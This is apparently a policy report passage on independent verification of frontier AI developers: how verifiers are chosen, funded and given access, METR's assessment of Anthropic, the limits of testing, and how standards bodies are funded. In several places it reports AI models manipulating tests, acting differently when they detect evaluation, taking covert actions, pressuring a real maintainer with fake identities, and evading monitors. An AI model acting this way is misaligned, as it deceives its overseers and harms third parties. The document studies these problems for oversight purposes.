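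Assigning verifiers to developers would be politically difficult. In 2010, the Senate voted for a system that would assign credit rating agencies to rate certain complex securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act required a study first, and the SEC never set up the system. Developers would also object to giving their most sensitive information to a firm they had not chosen. Letting them reject one candidate for a stated security reason would be a fair compromise.

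With pooled fees, developers would pay into a government-run fund, which would then pay the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act already has large developers pay fees to cover the cost of registration, so collecting the money would require little new administration. Pooling works poorly on its own, because developers could still choose lenient verifiers. The fees must also be high enough to pay for careful work. The Gujarat experiment nearly doubled auditors' pay. Given the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $10 billion over three years, verification that cost $10 million a year would be at most about 0.3 percent of a very large developer's spending on AI development.

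Rotation requires a developer to change verifiers every few years. A new verifier has no reason to defend its predecessor's mistakes and may notice problems the old one had stopped seeing. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, because auditors still needed a reputation that would attract the next client. Each change also discards what the old verifier had learned about the company. Rotation would be most useful at the end of an assigned term.

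Public auditors do not need to please clients, but they depend on budgets and politicians. The European think tank interface recommends that governments support private assessors with grants and expand their own evaluation bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Grants would make small assessors less dependent on developers. In Gujarat, however, more frequent government inspections improved compliance only modestly and at a high cost, because officials had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up, according to a research summary on Grantome, a database of grants.

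Government staff would be more useful checking a sample of private verifiers' work than replacing the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act allows repeat assessments but does not require any. A good rule would have the Commerce Department's CAISI repeat the main tests behind one in five reports, chosen at random. If CAISI caught half of the lenient reports it checked, a lenient report would have a 10 percent chance of being detected, which is the break-even point for the verifier with four clients in the earlier example. Using government staff would also avoid relying on competing verifiers, which might go easy on one another.

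Congress should make these checks compulsory, because a regulator may otherwise put them off. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but had still not started on-site back-checks four years later. A former official said that the regulator had adopted only the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later.

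## What verifiers can see and what they can measure

A verifier with no conflict of interest can still reach the wrong verdict if the developer shows it too little, or if nobody has a good test for the danger. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models that were finished or nearly finished. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some outsiders work inside the companies, on quite different terms.

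### Grades of access

Any customer can send prompts to a released model and read its answers. An assessor with only this access can prove that a model gives dangerous help by getting one such answer. But if the model refuses, the assessor cannot tell without deeper access whether it lacks the knowledge or has only been trained not to share it.

| What the assessor gets | What it can find out |
|---|---|
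| The released model | Whether ordinary users can get dangerous help |
| Versions without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who defeated its safeguards |
| Raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working out an answer | Whether the model plans to deceive, or suspects a test |
| Internal models and logs of their use | Whether models have misbehaved inside the company |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and how fast models are improving |
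| Documents and staff | How the company makes decisions and whether it follows its own procedures |

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged tests of hacking, laboratory planning, deception and the ability to work independently for long periods. These tests are useful, but they evaluate the model, not the company.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo adds that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose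 much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR received access to participating companies' most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR also spent three weeks with Redwood Research testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report that links to coverage of the exercise, they found vulnerabilities in the system. Prompting a released model would not have revealed these. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working systems, though METR had not verified this.

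Deep access carries risks, because an assessor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An assessor's tests can also affect people outside the test. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. Assessors should therefore meet the same security and containment standards as the developers they assess.

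### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an assessment need to know how much of it depends on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | What the auditor must do | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems in a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes; the best current practice in January 2026 |
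| AAL-2 | Get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions on trust, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, and rule out any deception by the company that would change the findings | No |

The top level is hard because an auditor normally works from records the company supplies. Even an auditor who reads every training log cannot easily show that the company did not omit a training job from them. To rule that out, the auditor would need an independent way to check what the company's chips were doing, and researchers have not yet made such methods practical.

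The scheme's auditors would cover everyday errors, the security of user data and social harms such as addiction to chatbots, as well as catastrophic risk. Depending on the purpose of the audit, they might have access to model internals, training processes, governance records, staff and details of how the company divides its computing power. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

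They also want audit conclusions to expire. A finding that a model is safe may become misleading within days if the developer changes the model or gives it new tools. Each finding should therefore state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. This is a better rule than a fixed annual or six-monthly schedule, but it requires continuous monitoring to detect when an assumption has failed.

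Without such labels, a developer could advertise a brief AAL-1 review as "independently verified", the same phrase a rival might use after opening its training records. Requiring every public report to state its level would add almost no work.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, leading developers promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six METR staff, whom it compared to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

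These terms are a clear improvement on earlier ones. Under the old arrangement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers had to trust that Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review too.

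OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and listed four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave and work internally. Each of the four has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
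| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control; six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; special rule for what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitoring is planned | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | As above, and no results on models used only internally |
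| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will study at least one unreleased model but cannot publish results about it. This is the worst restriction in any of the agreements, because outsiders can test released models themselves but can learn about unreleased ones only from someone with access.

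Transluce has one good safeguard against this. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. The committee can therefore act on findings that the public never sees. But its members oversee OpenAI from within the same organisation, so a regulator should get the complete findings too.

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of a pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on September 12. OpenAI, however, presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which is a fair description because the project's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

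The pilots also differ from the audits that Illinois will require. The pilots examine models and safeguards, and none is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its risk framework, so OpenAI will still need a compliance auditor.

METR accepts no payment from Anthropic for its work there, and Transluce accepts none from the companies it assesses. This removes a financial reason to be lenient, but both still need the company's permission to continue. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would give auditors a legal right of access, so they would have less reason to worry about losing it if they criticised the company.

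### Staff who talk to assessors

Records show what a company did, but an assessor often has to ask staff why it did it, or which records to look for. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

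The rule rightly gives OpenAI a chance to correct mistakes, since an engineer may misremember or describe a colleague's project wrongly. But it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of a true and embarrassing statement. A better rule would let the assessor publish the statement alongside the company's objection, without naming the engineer, unless the statement contained trade secrets.

Staff also have to feel safe talking. On October 9, a week before Anthropic announced METR's new access, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".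 The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were fair. A company has to be able to punish employees who leak secrets, and employees who work with an assessor are not entitled to send it whatever they like. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, employees who do not know exactly what they are allowed to share may now tell assessors less.

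Companies could reduce the problem by giving staff a written list of what they may share and through which channel, and by promising not to punish anyone who follows it. So far, neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act protects staff who talk to outside evaluators. A law that gives an auditor access to staff should also forbid the developer from punishing them for answering the auditor's questions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

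METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on what deep access can achieve. METR asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. If a company's models improve twice as fast, it has half as long to prepare safeguards for each new level of capability. Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for such acceleration.

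METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project from August 12 to October 29. It held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, along with Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR got more access than it expected, but neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

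The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before that.

| Analysis | Speed of progress relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
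| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The wider range comes from changing assumptions such as how difficulty varies between tasks, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The team was not unanimous, and the overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

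METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, a company progressing at twice its old rate would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

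Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number in informal Slack polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why the staff's figure does not contradict a doubling.

In Cotra's model, capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find, which pushes the figure towards ten. The model is crude,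 and its close match with the poll may be luck, but it shows why an assessor should not use a productivity survey to measure a company's progress.

### What Anthropic redacted

The redacted material made up most of METR's best evidence. It included estimates of progress in training methods, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks that might slow progress. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing the continuing speed-up to AI are also missing. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

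Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence, that it could help rivals speed up, is serious because publication could then increase the danger METR was measuring. But a company would give the same reason for hiding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and the public cannot tell which kind of evidence is being withheld. METR could at least publish a table describing what it had seen but could not discuss.

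Redactions mattered far less in earlier assessments. Sato, a METR employee, wrote that the redactions to METR's GPT-5 evaluation had no effect on its conclusions or tone. That evaluation relied mostly on METR's own tests of the model, which METR could describe freely, whereas the new assessment relied on the company's secrets. In future assessments too, the public will likely be able to check less of the evidence the deeper an assessor looks.

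A second reader with the right to see the unredacted report would help. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, recommends that developers file the unredacted version confidentially with a regulator and that someone rule on contested redactions. If a law had required this for METR's report, a government expert could have checked whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a blunter method, a congressional subpoena.

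METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. A company that can withdraw a question during an assessment controls part of the result. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation in the information that auditors should be able to see.

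### The August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was only slightly under two, and although it suspected that this was too high, it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

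METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. From figures in the private version, it calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording mattered because the policy's threshold was a doubling, and a reader of the public version would have thought that Anthropic was safely below it.

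In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it found that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a Claude model automating research was very low.

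Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In the week METR published its findings, the company wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and by November 10 it had declared that it had met the threshold. The timing does not prove that METR caused the change.

METR's outside check found a misleading statement that no test of a public model could have revealed. The check worked because METR could read the private version and had the expertise to recalculate the figures. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic had assessed the risk and published a report on time, and still missed the misleading statement. New York's proposed audit comes closest to making this kind of check routine, because verifiers would compare a developer's public statements with what they find.

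METR's work with Anthropic is weaker evidence about mandatory verification in general, because Anthropic volunteered and METR already knew the company well from earlier reviews. A developer that resented its verifier could answer every question slowly and literally.

### Why a clean test result proves little

Even an assessor with full access is limited by its tests. They can show that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but a model may fail only because the tester did not try hard enough.

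Suppose a model completes a difficult step in a cyberattack in 2 percent of its attempts. An assessor who tries ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing no successes. With a hundred tries, the chance of missing the ability falls to 13 percent. A criminal who can run the model a thousand times is almost certain to succeed. A verifier that reports "the model failed our test" should therefore say how many attempts the model was given.

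Better prompts, tools or additional training can also raise a model's score. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. In 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour, and concluded that testing before release was not enough on its own to manage risk. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

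Another problem with testing a model's behaviour is that the model may act differently when it recognises a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes a joint experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI measured this. They trained models to follow rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. Across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

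The models often reasoned that someone was testing them, which weakens this result. The researchers found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of a test than when they were not. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect models recognising the test, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4 percent. A verifier that saw only the models' answers would have missed this reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes later joint work which found that models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to reward over what users ask for as reinforcement learning goes on.

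A model is less likely to mistake real use for a test, which is one reason to search the logs of internal models. But misbehaviour may be rare there, and a model could detect that its developer monitors the logs.

### Missing and worn-out tests

Khan points out that evaluators have no accepted way to measure loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself, and that even methods for biological and cyber risks remain unsettled. Yet frameworks have to address loss of control as one of the catastrophic risks. Two verifiers could test for it differently and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

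The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. A model that seems harmless in a conversation may be dangerous once a customer connects it to laboratory equipment.

Existing tests also become less useful when every new model scores close to 100 percent, because the scores no longer show which model is better, or by how much. METR noted that this was increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Verifiers will need a steady supply of harder tests, which somebody has to develop and pay for.

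Apollo's answer is to have developers state specific claims about safety, which the assessor then tries to disprove. At OpenAI it will examine four:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control;
- strong tests do not provoke them to try;
- they have not tried during internal use;
- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Assessing each claim separately is more informative than giving a single score, because each claim needs different evidence and a flaw in one test does not invalidate the rest. The claim about detection matters most, because finding no attempts at misbehaviour in tests or logs would mean little if a model could hide its reasoning. An assessor should therefore examine it first, for instance by planting examples of misbehaviour and counting how many the company's monitors catch. If the monitors caught 60 of 100, a clean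 record over the past year would be much weaker evidence than if they had caught 99.

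## Standards bodies and how they are funded

Verifiers will need harder tests for each new generation of models, and their results will be comparable only if they use the same methods. A standards body's job is to supply those methods. In the United States the obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's CAISI, but it has a budget of $10 million, no permanent director and no statute establishing it. The FRONTIER Act would give a new office the power to set standards but authorize no money for it.

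### What a standards body supplies

Suppose two verifiers test different models to see whether they can help a novice make a nerve agent. One asks 50 questions once each, with the model's safeguards on. The other asks 500 questions ten times each, with the safeguards off and a search tool attached. A regulator could learn almost nothing from their scores about which model was more dangerous. A standard test method would specify the number of attempts, the tools, the state of the safeguards and the scoring. The standards body would have to keep the questions secret, or developers could train their models on them.

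A standards body can also set the minimum contents of a risk framework and the criteria for licensing verifiers. Officials can write both in months because the work is mostly judgment and legal drafting. Test methods require research, so nobody can promise when they will be ready.

### CAISI's budget and independence

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though bills and older documents use the name CAISI. No statute establishes the center, so the administration could probably close it as easily as it renamed it.

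President Trump signed the 2026 funding law on January 23, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The law gave NIST $1.85 billion. That included $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress who wanted more money for AI testing. Roll Call gives CAISI's share as "up to" $10 million. Britain's equivalent has about eight times as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Anthropic spent $10 million on computing roughly every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. If an expert costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISI's budget would cover 25 people, with no money left for other expenses.

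The center has also lost leaders quickly. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings the AI industry disliked. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen, but prominence would be of little use to the center if nobody trusted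 it.

The more immediate problem for verifiers is that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, including its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Verifiers cannot adopt test methods they have never seen. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing.

### Proposals to fund a federal body

An authorization sets out what Congress may spend on an agency, and an appropriation provides the money. The larger figures below are all authorizations, so Congress could pass CAISI's statute and still appropriate only $10 million for it.

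| Law or proposal | Who sets standards | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 funding law | CAISI | Up to $10 million appropriated |
| House Science Committee bill | CAISI | $20 million a year authorized, 2027 to 2032 |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI | $100 million a year authorized, 2027 to 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | No sum authorized; fees for registration only |

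Representative Obernolte, who wrote the Science Committee's bill, called its $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but put off the decision.

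The Great American AI Act draft would also have made CAISI permanent. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks that even with a budget of roughly $100 million a year, the main constraints would be hiring scarce experts, whom companies can pay far more, and building classified computing facilities. Testing a finished model is comparatively cheap.

An increase on that scale does not look imminent. Senate appropriators released five of their fiscal 2027 bills on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The administration had asked Congress to cut the Commerce Department's budget by 12.4 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The department could still spend more on CAISI with a smaller budget, but the money would have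 to come from other programs.

### The Under Secretary's office

Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act draft. The U.S. House text omits CAISI, which was in the draft, and doesn't mention NIST. It gives the rulemaking to an Under Secretary whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint, apparently without a Senate vote. That would fill the post faster but leave the Under Secretary more dependent on the Secretary's goodwill.

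Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to:

- set minimum requirements for risk frameworks;
- write the rules for licensing and overseeing verifiers;
- define which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties;
- set up confidential channels for reports on safety incidents and on risks from internal use.

For the first three, the Under Secretary would have to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain the final decision. A new office would have to do this while hiring its first staff. It would then have to review every incident report from a developer and rule on disputed redactions in verifiers' reports within 30 days of a request.

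The bill's only fee covers the cost of registering large developers. Registration involves collecting statements about owners and contacts and publishing a list, which a couple of clerks could do. The money for licensing verifiers and writing standards would have to come from the Commerce Department's existing budget or a later appropriation.

The bill also doesn't require anyone to develop test methods. Applicants for a verifier's license propose their own benchmarks, and the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments only have to consider existing practice. The sponsors could easily fix these omissions in the revised version that Representative Trahan outlined in November.

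### Illinois, California and the EU

Illinois charges each developer a pro rata share of the state's costs. The funding does not depend on the legislature's yearly budget decisions, and taxpayers do not pay for overseeing a few very rich companies.

California's stakeholder working groups bring in expertise that the state could not afford to hire, but they will tend to favour whoever can spare people to attend. Small civil society groups probably can't send a specialist to every meeting, as large developers can.

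In the EU, the Commission's AI Office oversaw the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies, academics and campaigners. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, though many of them work on matters other than frontier models. Formal technical standards come from committees of CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies. Employers usually pay for the experts on these committees, so the public cost is low and industry is well represented.

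The committees missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for standards on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring tools. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for those uses until the standards were ready or a final date arrived, whichever came first. The Code for frontier models was also late, but it came out about three weeks before the duties began and a year before the Commission could fine anyone.

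### Duties that begin before the methods exist

On June 18, 2026, Khan described the American version of this problem in a line-by-line critique of OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework*, published on June 2. OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, require testing by CAISI before release, and preempt state laws on the same risks.

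Khan objects that the blueprint's duties depend on earlier steps that it leaves out. Testing for severe risks requires agreed tests, and outside assessment requires qualified assessors, whom CAISI would have to certify. Both could take years, while preemption takes effect as soon as Congress chooses. If Congress enacted everything together, it could displace state law before the federal system worked. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

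OpenAI had partly anticipated this. Its blueprint would build up CAISI's staff and funding first, add responsibilities gradually, and make testing mandatory only once the center had enough expertise. It would preempt state laws once the federal framework is "in place", which could mean either enacted or working. But if CAISI missed the deadline for testing a model, the developer could release it anyway, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

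The FRONTIER Act, introduced five weeks after the critique, avoids part of the problem because no developer needs a verifier until a year after the first verifier gets a license. But its preemption clause has no delayed start. The dates below assume the bill becomes law on January 1, 2027.

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Preemption of state law | January 1, 2027 |
| Transparency reports when a model is released | January 1, 2027 |
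| Channel for incident reports | By June 30, 2027 |
| Minimum requirements for frameworks; licensing rules | By June 30, 2027 |
| Risk frameworks and compliance auditors | By January 1, 2028 |
| Verifiers for the largest developers | A year after the first license |
| Common test methods | None |

If the clause displaced California's existing law, no American statute would require a risk framework for most of 2027, and incident reporting could lapse for six months. Immature science would not be the cause, since developers already have frameworks and California already takes incident reports. Congress could prevent the gap by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal one began.

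### Whether practice will produce the methods

The lack of test methods is a harder problem. Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply to Khan that if everyone waits for agreed methods, nobody will pay to develop them. Licensed verifiers would have paying clients and a reason to invest in new methods, as Hadfield and Clark hoped, and the government could turn the methods that worked into standards.

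Congress made financial audits compulsory for companies selling shares to the public in the 1930s, before the profession had adopted general auditing standards. One of the most important improvements followed a scandal in 1938, when investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of assets, including stock in warehouses that its auditors had never visited. Auditors then began to check inventories in person routinely. Verifiers of bioweapons safeguards can't be allowed to learn from failures in this way, because the harm could be far greater than the losses investors absorbed.

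Whether practice will produce the missing methods depends on why they are missing. Better tests of whether a model can help with laboratory work may mainly need money and specialists, which paying clients would provide. For loss of control, researchers do not agree on what to measure, and a verifier with a deadline every six months will probably use whatever test it has. Competition could also slow learning, because a verifier's method is part of what it sells, which gives it a reason to keep the method secret. The Under Secretary should therefore license verifiers only if they share their methods and raw results with one another, leaving out dangerous details.

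Khan also recommends that Congress consider having the government do the assessments itself. The federal program that approves cloud services relies on private assessors because there are too many services for officials to handle. That reason is weak for frontier AI, which has about five developers, and government assessors wouldn't be paid by the companies they assess. Khan accepts that the number of assessments could grow as companies release more versions. The bigger obstacle is that CAISI currently looks too small for the work and too close to the White House.

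### Industry influence on the tests

Any standards body will need help from the developers, who employ most of the experts and own the models. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and would rely partly on measurements from the developers. Khan warns that a neutral law is in effect an industry regime if it is built on benchmarks the industry wrote.

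In METR's assessment of Anthropic, different reasonable assumptions put the company's acceleration well below or well above a doubling. A developer that chose the assumptions could therefore put itself on either side of its own threshold.

Companies already supply some of the tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. It was Scale's first benchmark under a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. The benchmark may still be excellent, but someone with no connection to Meta should check it before a regulator relies on it.

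Khan proposes that companies contribute while the public body publishes the methods, has independent experts validate them and makes the final decision. The body would also need rules on recusal and on staff moving between it and developers, because many of its best recruits will come from those companies and may hope to return.

### Public funding or fees

The best argument for public funding is that test methods benefit everyone and have to exist before there are many licensed firms to charge. A body funded by fees may also come to treat the companies paying them as customers. American drug companies pay for much of the Food and Drug Administration's work on medicines, and every five years the agency negotiates the terms with them, including how quickly it will review new drugs. Faster reviews help patients too, but a safety body should not have to negotiate its deadlines with the companies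 it oversees.

Public funding has its own weakness because politicians can withhold it. CAISI depends entirely on public money, has received too little of it, and has had no protection from the White House.

How a fee works matters more than who pays it. Voluntary contributions are the worst option. Before its collapse, Enron considered giving $500,000 to the body that writes international accounting standards, and its auditor asked whether the money would bring access to the process. Congress addressed this risk in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which funds the main American accounting standards body through a compulsory fee on public companies. The fee is divided according to the companies' market value, and they have to pay it even if they dislike a standard.

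AI standards could use the same arrangement. Congress would pay for basic research on test methods, and developers would pay for licensing and oversight through a fee set by formula. The FRONTIER Act needs only a small amendment for its fee to cover the cost of the whole Act instead of registration alone. Even if five very large developers had to raise $100 million a year between them, each would pay $20 million, which is at most about 0.6 percent of what a company in that tier spends on AI development.

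## Penalties, emergency orders and the government's power to stop a model

State fines for breaking frontier AI laws are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies that would pay them. The FRONTIER Act would allow much larger fines and let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop developing, releasing or using a model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department already forced a company to withdraw two models, using export controls that Congress wrote for other purposes.

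### Fines and who can seek them

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Who brings the case |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General, or state attorneys general who opt in |
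| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 per day | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | US Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

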